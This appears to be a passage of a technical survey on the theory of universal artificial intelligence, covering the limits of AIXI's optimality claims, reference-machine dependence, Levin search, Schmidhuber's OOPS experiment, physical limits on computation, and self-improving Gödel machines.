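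The theorem does not cover AIXI itself. It applies to a Bayesian agent whose prior contains only environments of the suitable class, whereas AIXI's prior contains every computable environment, including all those with traps. AIXI therefore guards against traps even in environments that have none. Leike and Hutter conclude that, without further assumptions about the reference machine, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed in every ergodic Markov decision process, every slot-machine problem or every prediction task. When Legg writes that universal agents converge to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can, he must mean agents whose prior matches the setting. In his survey, Hutter claims only that "a variant is self-optimizing".

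AIXI's estimate of the reward it will earn under its own policy does converge to the true value in any computable environment. Leike and Hutter stress that this does not hold for actions it never takes. Facing the deadly lever in world B, AIXI would perfectly predict its reward of 1 per step but never find out about the reward of 3.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter wanted to turn an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. Their score for a policy π is

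Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν, K(ν) is the complexity of the environment, and V(π, ν) is the total reward the policy can expect there. They require that no environment pays more than 1 in total, which keeps the sum finite without a discount.

If the two worlds with the deadly lever were the only environments, weighted by their probabilities, one could compute the score by hand. The largest possible total over three steps is 9, so one divides all rewards by 9. Staying earns 3/9 in both worlds and scores 0.33. Pulling the lever every time earns the maximum in world B and nothing in world A, so it scores 0.2.

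A policy's score is its expected reward under the universal prior, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this quantity. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score, provided the score and the agent use the same reference machine, the same class of environments and the same treatment of later rewards. Hutter described this property in 2002 as balanced Pareto optimality. A rival may do better than AIXI in some environments, but its weighted gains there cannot exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. Calling AIXI the most intelligent agent because of its score therefore repeats its definition, and the claim is justified only to the extent that the score is a good measure of intelligence.

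Legg and Hutter justify the score's weights by Occam's razor, and point out that intelligence tests also reward a preference for simplicity. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because a very complicated environment may give the full reward whatever the agent does. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The number puzzle shows that people share a preference for some simple patterns. Legg and Hutter also need program length on a particular machine to measure the simplicity people prefer, and the puzzle doesn't show that it does.

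The score is also hard to use as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a program can only approach its value in the limit, so building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Leike and Hutter add that, because discounting gives distant rewards very little weight, a policy can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first few actions in a finite table and doing anything afterwards, though nobody has a general method for filling in such a table.

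### Bad universal priors

In prediction, changing the reference machine adds a constant to the error bound, and its effect becomes negligible with enough data. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. They constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy by assigning high probability to a permanent loss of reward if it deviates.

The construction starts from any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and adds a special environment to the universal prior. As long as the agent keeps to the policy, this environment behaves as the original prior predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero and stays there. The special environment has a weight of one half, and the original prior is scaled down to a weight of half of some small number, say 0.01, so the odds in favour of the special environment are 100 to 1. These odds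 don't change while the agent complies, because both alternatives give the same probability to everything it sees. If rewards range from 0 to 1, departing from the policy has an expected value below 0.01, because it leads to zero reward if the special environment is the true one. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it.

The policy can be poor. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that predicts every third bit correctly. The policy's average reward of one third is far above the threshold, so AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior never departs from it, even though guessing at random would do better.

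A dogmatic prior is still universal, and a small change to the reference machine can produce one. With a threshold of 0.01, the new machine can run any program of the original with seven extra bits. In Solomonoff induction, those bits would raise the bound on the total squared error by about 2.4. In AIXI, they can fix the agent's behaviour permanently, because the agent has to act to obtain the data that would correct its bias, whereas a predictor receives such data regardless of its predictions.

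Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior for an agent with a finite lifetime of *m* steps. If the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, the new machine reads *m* random bits before each program, one for each step, and swaps the agent's action wherever the bit is 1. Every pattern of swaps is equally likely, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. All policies are then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

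These priors make the Legg–Hutter score relative to the choice of machine as well. An AIXI whose dogmatic prior enforces a bad policy scores close to the minimum on the original machine. One can also keep AIXI the same and change the weights in the score. Suppose an environment where AIXI's first action ends all reward, and any other first action brings full reward forever, gets a weight of 0.999. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a suitable choice of machine, a policy that does nothing can score within any chosen margin of the highest score.

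A defender of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. The machine behind the indifference prior, for example, has no program of *m* bits or fewer and has to be built for one particular lifetime. But it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. One could require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, but the dogmatic machine passes this test if its policy is simple, such as doing nothing. Translation one way takes only seven bits, and the other way it takes little more than a description of the policy and of the original machine. The rule also doesn't specify which machine counts as ordinary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without presupposing one. He imagined machines simulating one another, with probabilities that depend on the length of the translators,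 and looked for a distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

The theorem shows that a universal prior does not guarantee good behavior, though it does not show that AIXI would behave badly on a machine based on an everyday programming language. The lever example suggests that the weakness does not depend on contrived machines, since a prior probability of two thirds for the deadly world is enough to stop the agent from ever finding out whether it is in that world. Hutter described a similar case. He thought the AIXI robot would probably commit suicide if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever after its death, a belief it could not test without acting on it.

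### Which optimality claims survive

AIXI is still Pareto-optimal, but so is every other policy, as the trick world with two levers showed. Such a world needs to store only one history and one action, so it is computable even when the policy it rewards is not. It also needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is trivial even in classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

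| Claim about AIXI | Status |
|---|---|
| Highest expected reward under its own prior | True by definition |
| Highest Legg–Hutter score | True if the score uses AIXI's own reference machine |
| Pareto-optimal | True of every policy |
| Learns to predict the reward from its own policy | True in every computable environment |
| Self-optimising | True of variants whose prior covers only a suitable class |
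| Asymptotically optimal in all computable environments | False |

In 2003 Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015 he and Leike concluded that every optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the reference machine, a parameter the 2003 description left out. They also concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

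Hutter had also conjectured that AIXI was asymptotically optimal in a weak sense. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) distinguish this from strong asymptotic optimality, which requires full convergence to optimal performance. Weak optimality requires convergence only on average over time, so the agent may forever keep running experiments that reduce its reward if they become rare enough. Orseau refuted the conjecture by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. His result applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class.

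No agent that follows a fixed rule can meet the strong version. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of one half and "down" gives nothing. To be strongly optimal, the agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down". Lattimore and Hutter then construct a second world that is the same until that point, but in which a long run of "down" afterwards leads to a permanent reward of 1. The agent never makes such a run, so it cannot tell the two worlds apart, and it continues to receive at most one half when it could expect at least three quarters.

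For the weak version, the results depend on the discount. If the agent discounts by a fixed percentage, some policy is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It resembles AIXI with bursts of exploration added. No computable policy qualifies, because the environment could be a short program that runs the policy and rewards only the actions the policy does not choose. If the weight of step *k* is 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so that the horizon grows with the agent's age, no policy qualifies, because exploring thoroughly would repeatedly take up a fixed share of the agent's life. However, a Bayesian agent needs such a growing horizon in ergodic processes, where a few experiments are enough.

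### What added exploration gains and risks

In 2013 Lattimore extended the approach to environments that involve chance, with an agent called BayesExp. It is weakly optimal in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine, so a dogmatic prior cannot keep it on a bad policy forever. Leike and Hutter point out that, to achieve this, BayesExp has to take actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

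Thompson sampling, an old method from statistics, carries the same risk, which is easy to calculate here. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that its expected future reward converges to the best possible, even in environments that involve chance. In the deadly lever example, the agent draws world B one time in five and pulls the lever. Its probabilities don't change until it pulls, so the chance that it has pulled within ten draws is 89 per cent, and in the long run it is certain to pull. In world B, it then earns 3 a step, while AIXI would have stayed at 1. In world A, it earns nothing from then on, yet still counts as asymptotically optimal. Weighted by the prior, its long-run average is 0.6 a step, compared with 1 for AIXI.

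An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment it still considers possible, so it would pull the lever at once. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves its title claim for finite classes of environments and for compact ones, which are infinite classes that a finite number of members can approximate closely. For deterministic environments, it also proves a limit on the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of the best possible, whereas AIXI has no comparable limit.

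*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) claims the strong version of the standard. The impossibility proof does not rule this out, because it treats a policy as a fixed function from histories to actions. An agent that chooses randomly at each step can let its probability of choosing "down" shrink towards zero, so that its expected reward approaches the best possible. If the probability shrinks slowly enough, long runs of "down" keep occurring, and the agent discovers whatever they lead to.

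Any guarantee about how much reward an agent loses while learning requires an assumption about the environment. Leike calls an environment recoverable if the agent can make up for its mistakes, and shows that Thompson sampling's total loss in such environments grows more slowly than time, so the loss per step approaches zero. The environment with the harmless lever is recoverable and the one with the deadly lever is not, but an agent that has never pulled the lever cannot tell which one it is in.

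## The assumption of unlimited computation, and what physics allows

The theorems about Solomonoff induction and AIXI assume that computation takes no time or energy, but a physical machine uses both at every step of a calculation. The theories therefore apply to real machines only to the extent that a machine can approximate the ideals and that the guarantees still hold for the versions it can run.

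### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not limit-computable by default applies to an agent with an infinite lifetime. It doesn't quite contradict Hutter's 2012 survey, where he called AIXI's actions limit-computable for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps. For a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that the actions are not computable, but leave open whether they are limit-computable.

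No choice of reference machine makes AIXI computable. Suppose a program could calculate its actions. Then there is a computable environment that runs the same program, gives no reward as long as the agent acts as the program predicts, and gives full reward forever once the agent does anything else. Suppose this environment has a prior weight of one in a million. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so it eventually expects less than a millionth of the full reward from continuing to act as the program predicts. Any other action has an expected reward of at least a millionth of the full reward. AIXI would therefore switch, and the program would have calculated the wrong action.

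One obstacle to limit-computability is a tie between actions. A program can keep improving its estimates of each action's value, and if the true values differ, the better action eventually stays ahead. If the true values are equal, the estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, so the program never settles on a choice. Either action would do, but the program cannot detect the tie. It can avoid endless switching by keeping its current choice until another action looks better by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.01. Once its estimates are accurate enough, it stops switching.

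The other obstacle arises only with an infinite lifetime. Some programs in the universal prior print a few percepts and then nothing more, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end, and identifying those futures can be too hard even for a procedure allowed to run for ever. The definition also leads to odd choices. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1, and then the world ends. A second action gives almost no reward, and the world continues for ever without any more. An agent following the original definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter replaced the definition with one that counts every reward as it arrives. The expected total can then only rise as the calculation looks further ahead, and if the agent treats nearly equal actions as tied, its actions become limit-computable.

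| Agent | Are its exactly optimal actions limit-computable? | Are nearly optimal actions limit-computable? |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the computable law of its environment | Yes | Yes, and even computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Not settled | Yes |
| AIXI with an infinite lifetime, original definition | No, on some reference machines | No, on some reference machines |
| AIXI with an infinite lifetime, revised definition | Not settled | Yes |

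The top row shows that an agent that already knows the law of its world can compute a nearly optimal plan and halt, so planning is not the source of the trouble. AIXI cannot compute such a plan and halt because it has to learn the law from all programs at once, including those that never finish.

Limit-computability is also a weak property, since nobody can tell when the answers have settled. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) notes that the universal prior is computable in the limit but calls it practically infeasible. This infeasibility led him to propose the Speed Prior as a computable alternative.

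### Bounded agents and Levin search

To avoid assuming unlimited computation, Hutter proposed AIXItl, which limits each candidate program to *t* steps of running time and *l* bits of length. According to Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the resulting agent is superior to any other agent within the same limits, and its computing time is of the order of *t* · 2^*l*, where 2^*l* is the number of possible *l*-bit programs.

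That factor makes AIXItl impractical even with modest limits on program length and computation time. If programs are limited to 100 bits, which is less than 13 characters of text, and each runs for a billion steps, AIXItl needs about 10^39 steps to choose one action. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would take 40 trillion years. Ten years after that paper, Hutter still described AIXItl as computationally intractable.

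Levin's search procedure of 1973, known as Levin search, avoids fixing the limits in advance. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Every program *p* has a prior probability P(*p*), for instance 2 to the minus its length. The search then goes through these steps:

1. Set a time budget T, starting at one step.
2. Run each program for up to P(*p*) · T steps, including the time needed to check its answer.
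3. If no program has solved the problem, double T and start again.

If a program with a probability of one in a million solves the problem in 1,000 steps, it gets enough time once T reaches about a billion. In general, if the program needs *k* steps, the search takes *k*/P(*p*) steps, up to a small factor for the doubling and the repeated work. The search never spends a larger share of its time on a program than the program's prior probability. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) calls a searcher with this property bias-optimal, because it divides its time according to its initial bias.

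The slowdown of 1/P(*p*) stays the same however large the problem gets. If the best factoring program needs four times as long when the number of digits doubles, so does Levin search. Theorists therefore say that Levin search has the optimal order of running time. But the slowdown is a factor of about a billion for a 30-bit program and about 10^30 for a 100-bit program.

Hutter gives an example of how little such a ranking can mean. A variant called SIMPLE gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second of the remaining steps, and so on, so the program in position *k* runs 2^*k* times slower than it would alone. A variant called SEARCH divides time more sensibly and looks far better for programs a long way down the list. Yet SIMPLE is asymptotically just as good, because SEARCH is also a program on the list. If SEARCH were number 1,000, SIMPLE would run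 one step of it in every 2^1000 steps, but 2^1000 is a constant factor, so it doesn't affect the asymptotic ranking.

Levin search also applies to fewer problems than AIXI. Hutter notes that reinforcement learning does not fit the format Levin search requires, because nobody can quickly check whether a policy is good. Schmidhuber points out that evaluating a robot's behaviour may take the robot's entire lifetime.

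### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's algorithm of 2002 needs no quick check of the answers, because it looks for proofs that a program is correct. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes its main idea as searching the space of proofs instead of the space of programs. The user supplies a formal specification of the problem, for instance a slow program that is known to solve it. Three processes then run side by side:

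1. One process gets 10 per cent of the time. It lists all proofs in a formal system and picks out those which show that some program always gives the same answer as the specification and never takes longer than some formula says.
2. A second process, also with 10 per cent, evaluates these formulas for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest proven limit.
3. The third process gets 80 per cent and runs the best program found so far for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until it halts.

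Because only one program at a time gets a long run, the algorithm does not divide its time among billions of competitors. For any program *p* with a provable time limit *t*(*x*) on input *x*, Hutter proves that

total time ≤ 5 · *t*(*x*) + *d* · (time needed to evaluate *t*(*x*)) + *c*,

where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on *x*. His paper gets the 5 down to just above 4. Schmidhuber reports, from a personal communication with Hutter, that any factor above 1 is achievable.

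The constants in the theorem can be enormous. Hutter estimates *c* at about 40 · 2^(L+1) · L², up to a further unstated factor, where L is the length in bits of the proof that the first process has to find. He illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two *n* × *n* matrices. The ordinary method takes about 2*n*³ steps, and a known faster one takes a multiple of *n*^2.81. If the proof for the faster method were only 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, *c* would be around 10^309 steps (taking the unstated factor as 1). The guarantee would then begin to beat the ordinary method at about 10^103 rows. For smaller matrices, the theorem still holds but guarantees no improvement. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write down even one row of a matrix with 10^103 rows.

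Hutter admits that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about asymptotic notation, which treats 10^42 like any other constant. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." He thinks that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe, and that both Levin's search and Hutter's may therefore count as academic exercises.

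The theorem's second limitation matters more for agents. It covers only programs that come with a proof of correctness and a time limit. Programmers can usually supply these proofs for problems like solving a puzzle or computing the digits of pi. The restriction lets Hutter avoid Manuel Blum's theorem that, for some problems, every program can be replaced by a faster one. But Hutter concedes that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, and an agent in an unknown world seldom has a complete specification of its task.

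### A universal search on a personal computer

Schmidhuber tried to shrink the constant by letting the search learn from its earlier successes. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, works through a sequence of tasks and permanently stores each program that solves one. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful program and the other half on fresh ones. New programs may call the stored ones, copy and edit them, or change the probabilities that guide the rest of the search. Schmidhuber shows that OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as a perfectly bias-optimal searcher. Splitting its time, doubling the budget, and undoing the changes that failed programs make to memory each account for a factor of two.

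He tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks of different sizes on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. Searching through sequences of moves soon becomes hopeless, and Schmidhuber cites an expert's judgement that planning programs on the personal computers of the time tended to fail beyond 15 disks. But a very short program can generate the solution for any number of disks. To move *n* disks, it calls itself to move all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then calls itself again to move the others on top of it.

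Without first solving easier tasks, OOPS did not solve the Towers of Hanoi for more than three disks within a week. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks, in which it had to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. After about 0.3 days on a PC, it found a recursive program that solves the task for any number. Within two to three more days, it found a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, which it ran on every puzzle up to 30 disks. The whole experiment took four days and tested about 94 billion program prefixes.

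The final program had ten instructions. The first three raised the probability of every instruction in the stored program for the 1s and 2s, including those for defining and calling a procedure. The other seven built the Hanoi procedure. Schmidhuber calculates that without this increase the seven would have had a probability of about one in 22 trillion, and that finding them would have taken several years instead of days.

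The experiment shows that a universal search can benefit from experience, though much of the result came from the designer. Schmidhuber acknowledges that he built in substantial prior knowledge. OOPS started with 73 instructions, including one that moves a disk between two pegs, two that swap the pegs' roles, and others for defining and calling recursive procedures. He numbered the pegs, supplied the number of disks as an input, and raised the starting probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He also chose the training tasks to teach the system about recursion. OOPS does not generate easier tasks for itself, and a badly chosen series of tasks can take more time than it saves.

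The size of the vocabulary alone made a large difference. If all 73 instructions are equally likely, a particular sequence of seven has a probability of about 9 × 10^−14. If the vocabulary contains only the seven instructions that the solution uses, the probability is 1.2 × 10^−6, 13 million times higher. Schmidhuber estimates that OOPS could then have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without any training tasks, though its language would no longer have been universal.

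Hutter called OOPS the first practical implementation of universal search, a historically fair description, but its search time grows as steeply with the length of the solution as that of Levin search. With 73 equally likely instructions, each additional instruction multiplies the time by 73, so a search that takes several years for seven instructions takes centuries for eight. In 2004 Schmidhuber expected hardware to become a billion times faster over the following 30 years, which would allow fewer than five additional instructions in the same search time.

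### Energy, speed and memory

Schmidhuber also considered how far better hardware could take OOPS. He used Hans Bremermann's physical limit on computing speed, which is about 10^51 operations a second for a one-kilogram computer. At this limit, a computer with the mass of the Sun might find a 200-bit program that takes 10^20 steps to run in one minute. His estimate holds, since trying 2^200 such programs takes about 10^80 steps and the computer could perform about 10^83 in that time. For a 300-bit program, the same computer would need about 3 × 10^21 years. Schmidhuber concludes that OOPS will fail on such problems for centuries, because the speed of light limits how quickly anyone could gather more mass.

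*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list of the limits on any intelligent system. Hutter and Legg are among its authors, most of whom are researchers at Google DeepMind.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | The energy needed to erase information |
| Bremermann's limit | The speed of computation |
| Bekenstein bound | The information in a finite space with finite energy |
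| Speed of light | How fast information can travel |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace with enough precision |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build, and how fast |
| Ignorance | What a system can predict or control from imprecise and incomplete observations |
| Complexity theory | Problems whose computing cost grows too fast |
| Logic | Questions that no program or proof can settle |

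Landauer's principle gives the simplest estimate of how far an exhaustive search could get. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of a memory cell into one, and this loss of information must release heat. At an absolute temperature T, the heat is at least *k*T ln 2 per bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

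The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.1 × 10^20 joules. Dividing this by the energy needed to erase one bit gives 3.9 × 10^40 erasures, or about 2^135. If testing a program erased one bit, a year of the world's electricity would be enough to test every program of about 135 bits, or 17 characters of text. A 25% error in the electricity figure would change this length by less than half a bit. Cooling the computer to 3 K would reduce the energy per erasure by a factor of 100 and add fewer than seven bits to the length, even if the refrigeration used no energy.

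One erasure per program is a very generous assumption. If each test takes a billion erasures, the limit falls to 105 bits, and if each erasure uses a billion times the minimum energy, it falls by another 30 bits. More exact accounts have to consider the whole computation. Genewein and colleagues point to work by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert (2020) on the thermodynamic costs of Turing machines, and to Elija Perrier (2025), who used Landauer's principle to derive lower bounds on the energy that algorithmic intelligence uses. Genewein and colleagues expect the costs of Turing machines to inform the efficiency limits of future AI hardware.

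Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information. A reversible computer, whose every step can run backwards, can avoid this minimum by calculating without erasing anything. Schmidhuber points out that OOPS suits such a machine because it already undoes every change that a failed program makes. The limit on speed still applies. The table compares the world's electricity with the energy that computers would use if they ran for a year at the speed Schmidhuber quotes.

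| Resources for one year | Operations | Longest programs searched, one operation each | Longest programs searched, a billion operations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity, at Landauer's minimum for 300 K | 4 × 10^40 | 135 bits | 105 bits |
| A computer of one kilogram at Bremermann's limit | 3 × 10^58 | 194 bits | 164 bits |
| A computer with the mass of the Sun at Bremermann's limit | 6 × 10^88 | 295 bits | 265 bits |

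From the top row to the bottom, the number of operations grows by a factor of more than 10^48, but the length of the programs only about doubles. Improving the hardware by a factor of a thousand adds only ten bits to that length, so these estimates are more robust than most forecasts about technology.

Memory can run out even sooner than time. Schmidhuber gives the capacity of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer as 10^32 bits, or about 2^106. A machine that ran all programs side by side, as the procedure for approaching Kolmogorov complexity does, would fill this memory by the time it reached programs of 106 bits, even if each program needed only one bit of memory. A search that tests programs one after another can reuse the same memory, as OOPS does.

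The speed of light limits how well a large computer can work as a single agent. A signal takes more than 40 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, so parts of a computer that far apart could exchange only about 12 round-trip messages a second, if each waited for the last. The delay matters little when the parts search separate lists of programs, but an agent that has to combine their findings before each action must wait for them to arrive.

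Faster computing does not speed up the events that an agent must observe in order to learn. Genewein and colleagues mention the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as systems that a simulation may not reproduce precisely enough. A researcher who wants to know the effects of a drug after ten years may then have to wait ten years. The guarantees for Solomonoff induction and AIXI are stated in terms of observations, not calculations, so a faster computer does not shorten the time needed to collect them. Some of these observations may be available to an agent only if it acts, for example by pulling a lever to see what happens.

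### Exhaustive search and heuristics

These figures limit a learner that tries every program, but they do not show that intelligence has to stop at the same point, because a learner need not try every program. Genewein and colleagues themselves argue that adding computing power to a naive exhaustive search fails in nearly every domain beyond toy problems, even in chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. A chess program can estimate the value of a position without playing out every continuation, and a good prior can rule out most candidates before the search begins. Large neural networks have billions of adjustable numbers, so nobody could have found their values by trying every combination. Genewein and colleagues also note that the limits from complexity theory often describe the worst case, while approximate solutions often do well in practice. They add that the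 limits on their list do not easily settle whether a superintelligent system could, for example, cure ageing.

The OOPS experiment supports this argument. Cutting the vocabulary from 73 instructions to seven made the Hanoi solution 13 million times more probable, which reduced the search as much as shortening the program by 24 bits would. By the estimate above, achieving the same reduction through hardware would take 13 million times the world's electricity.

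A heuristic gains this advantage from an assumption about the problem. A search that favours some programs must spend less time on others. With the vocabulary of seven instructions, OOPS would have found the Hanoi solution quickly, but it could never have found a program that needed an eighth instruction. Physics therefore allows efficient learners, but a learner that is efficient because of such assumptions loses the guarantee for every computable world.

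A defender of universal search can reply that a designer need not choose between it and heuristics. When it is unclear which of two methods is better, Schmidhuber suggests running both in parallel at half speed, which takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone. A designer could split the machine's time equally between a set of heuristics and Levin search. The combination would be nearly as fast as the heuristics where they work, and it would keep Levin's guarantee everywhere else.

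The reply is formally correct, and the slowdown is small, but physics limits how much the universal search can contribute. A computer that used all the world's electricity, and only the Landauer minimum energy for each test, could test programs of at most about 135 bits in a year. If the heuristics miss a solution that needs a program of 1,000 bits, the universal search will not find it either, although a theorem guarantees that it eventually would. For problems of that size, the combined system performs only as well as its heuristics, and the guarantee for Levin search does not help in choosing them.

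## Gödel machines: self-improvement by proof

Levin search and Hutter's fastest algorithm never change how they search, so they keep the same enormous slowdown. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that can replace any of its own software, including the part that searches. The program makes a change only after finding a formal proof that the change raises its expected utility. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

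### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side on one computer. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning method, even AIXItl. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the machine's code. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect in the rest of its single life:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)].

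Here *s* is the current state of the computer, *Env* the state of the environment, *t* the current time and *T* the end of the machine's life. A designer could choose another goal, such as the highest reward in the worst case, provided it has a formal definition.

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designer writes into the initial code.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
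| Hardware | How each cycle changes the memory | The instruction pointer goes up by one unless the program jumps |
| Reward | The cost of each computing step and the value of each input | Total reward rises by 3 when a certain input reads 11 |
| Environment | The laws that might govern the inputs | The law is some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty | Standard arithmetic and probability theory | Bayes' rule |
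| Initial state | The original contents of the memory | Bits 7 to 9 start as 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula above |

Together, the hardware and initial-state axioms let the searcher work out what any program, including itself, would do on this computer. The initial code must contain a complete description of itself, which is possible because a program can print its own text. The axioms account for the time each computing step takes, so time spent looking for proofs counts against the machine.

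### One rewrite, from search to switch

A rewrite goes through five steps:

1. Try proof techniques. The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them as Levin search does.
2. Propose new code. One of these programs writes a candidate, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, into the memory.
3. Build a proof. The program can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, delete a line, or record the observed contents of part of the memory. It has no other way to alter the proof, so every line follows from the axioms and the observations.
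4. Check the last line. The search succeeds if this line is a "target theorem", which has the form *u*(switch at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁).
5. Switch. If *t*₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets a single bit that commits it to the change, waits until just after *t*₁, and hands control to the new code. That code may overwrite the solver, the searcher and the axioms.

The target theorem must specify a time because checking and switching take time, and a change that would have helped a minute ago may no longer do so. Timing also complicates observing the memory. The instruction pointer changes while a program is reading it, so the instruction for recording observations first tests whether the contents will stay the same, and does nothing if they won't.

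### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's theorem rules out the risk that a machine will miss a much better improvement by accepting the first one it finds. If the machine switches because it has proved a target theorem, and its axioms are consistent, then switching has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another rewrite later.

The proof is short. A machine that does not switch continues to search, so the utility of not switching includes the benefit of everything the searcher would find later. A target theorem therefore compares the new code with all of those later alternatives as well as with the old code.

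Suppose a machine has 800,000 steps left and its solver earns a reward of 1 every ten steps. Its searcher, which runs alongside the solver without slowing it, has found a program that earns 1 every five steps. Installing a program takes 1,000 steps, during which nothing else runs. The axioms also imply that another 10,000 steps of searching will produce a program that earns 1 every four steps.

| Choice | Total reward |
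|---|---|
| Keep the old code until the search produces the better program | 198,250 |
| Install the new program now and stop searching | 159,800 |
| Install the new program now and keep searching | 199,000 |

A rewrite that ends the proof search has no target theorem, even though it would double the rate of reward, because waiting would yield more reward overall. The rewrite that keeps the searcher does have a target theorem.

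A real machine could rarely predict what its searcher was about to find. Schmidhuber replies that a proof only has to establish which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is almost certainly worth a brief interruption if the machine will run for a long time. He also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, it is 8 pm, the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should set off now without first working out the details of the route.

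The theorem shows that a rewrite is "globally" optimal only relative to what the machine's present searcher would find, under its present axioms and utility function. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. If the axioms are too weak to prove any target theorem, the machine runs its original solver for life, and the optimality theorem still holds.

The searcher must also find its first proof at its original speed, with the full slowdown of Levin search. Schmidhuber points out that some first rewrites have short proofs. For example, a machine in a world where pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward might start with AIXItl, which needs a very long set-up phase before it acts. If the axioms describe the lever, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever. The designer has supplied the knowledge that makes this proof short,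 as Schmidhuber supplied knowledge to OOPS through its vocabulary.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a further limit, since any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, since people are hardly better off when no such proof exists. But the restriction to proofs is a real drawback, because people improve machines all the time without a proof. An engineer who tries two designs and keeps the faster one has good evidence for the choice, though the evidence may mislead.

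### Axioms about a physical computer

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. This is enough to support a claim about what follows from them, but not a claim about a physical machine, because consistent axioms can be false. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a lifetime of 100 years that proves it should spend the first ten building faster hardware. If the power supply fails after eight years, the machine gains nothing from this work. Its proof was valid but relied on a false premise about its lifetime.

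A false axiom can do more damage if an observation contradicts it. Suppose the hardware axioms imply that a certain bit stays at 0 unless an instruction changes it, but a stray particle flips it to 1. The machine can then prove from its axioms that the bit is 0 and record from observation that it is 1. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, usually in a few lines. The searcher could then prove a target theorem for any rewrite, including one that erases the machine's software.

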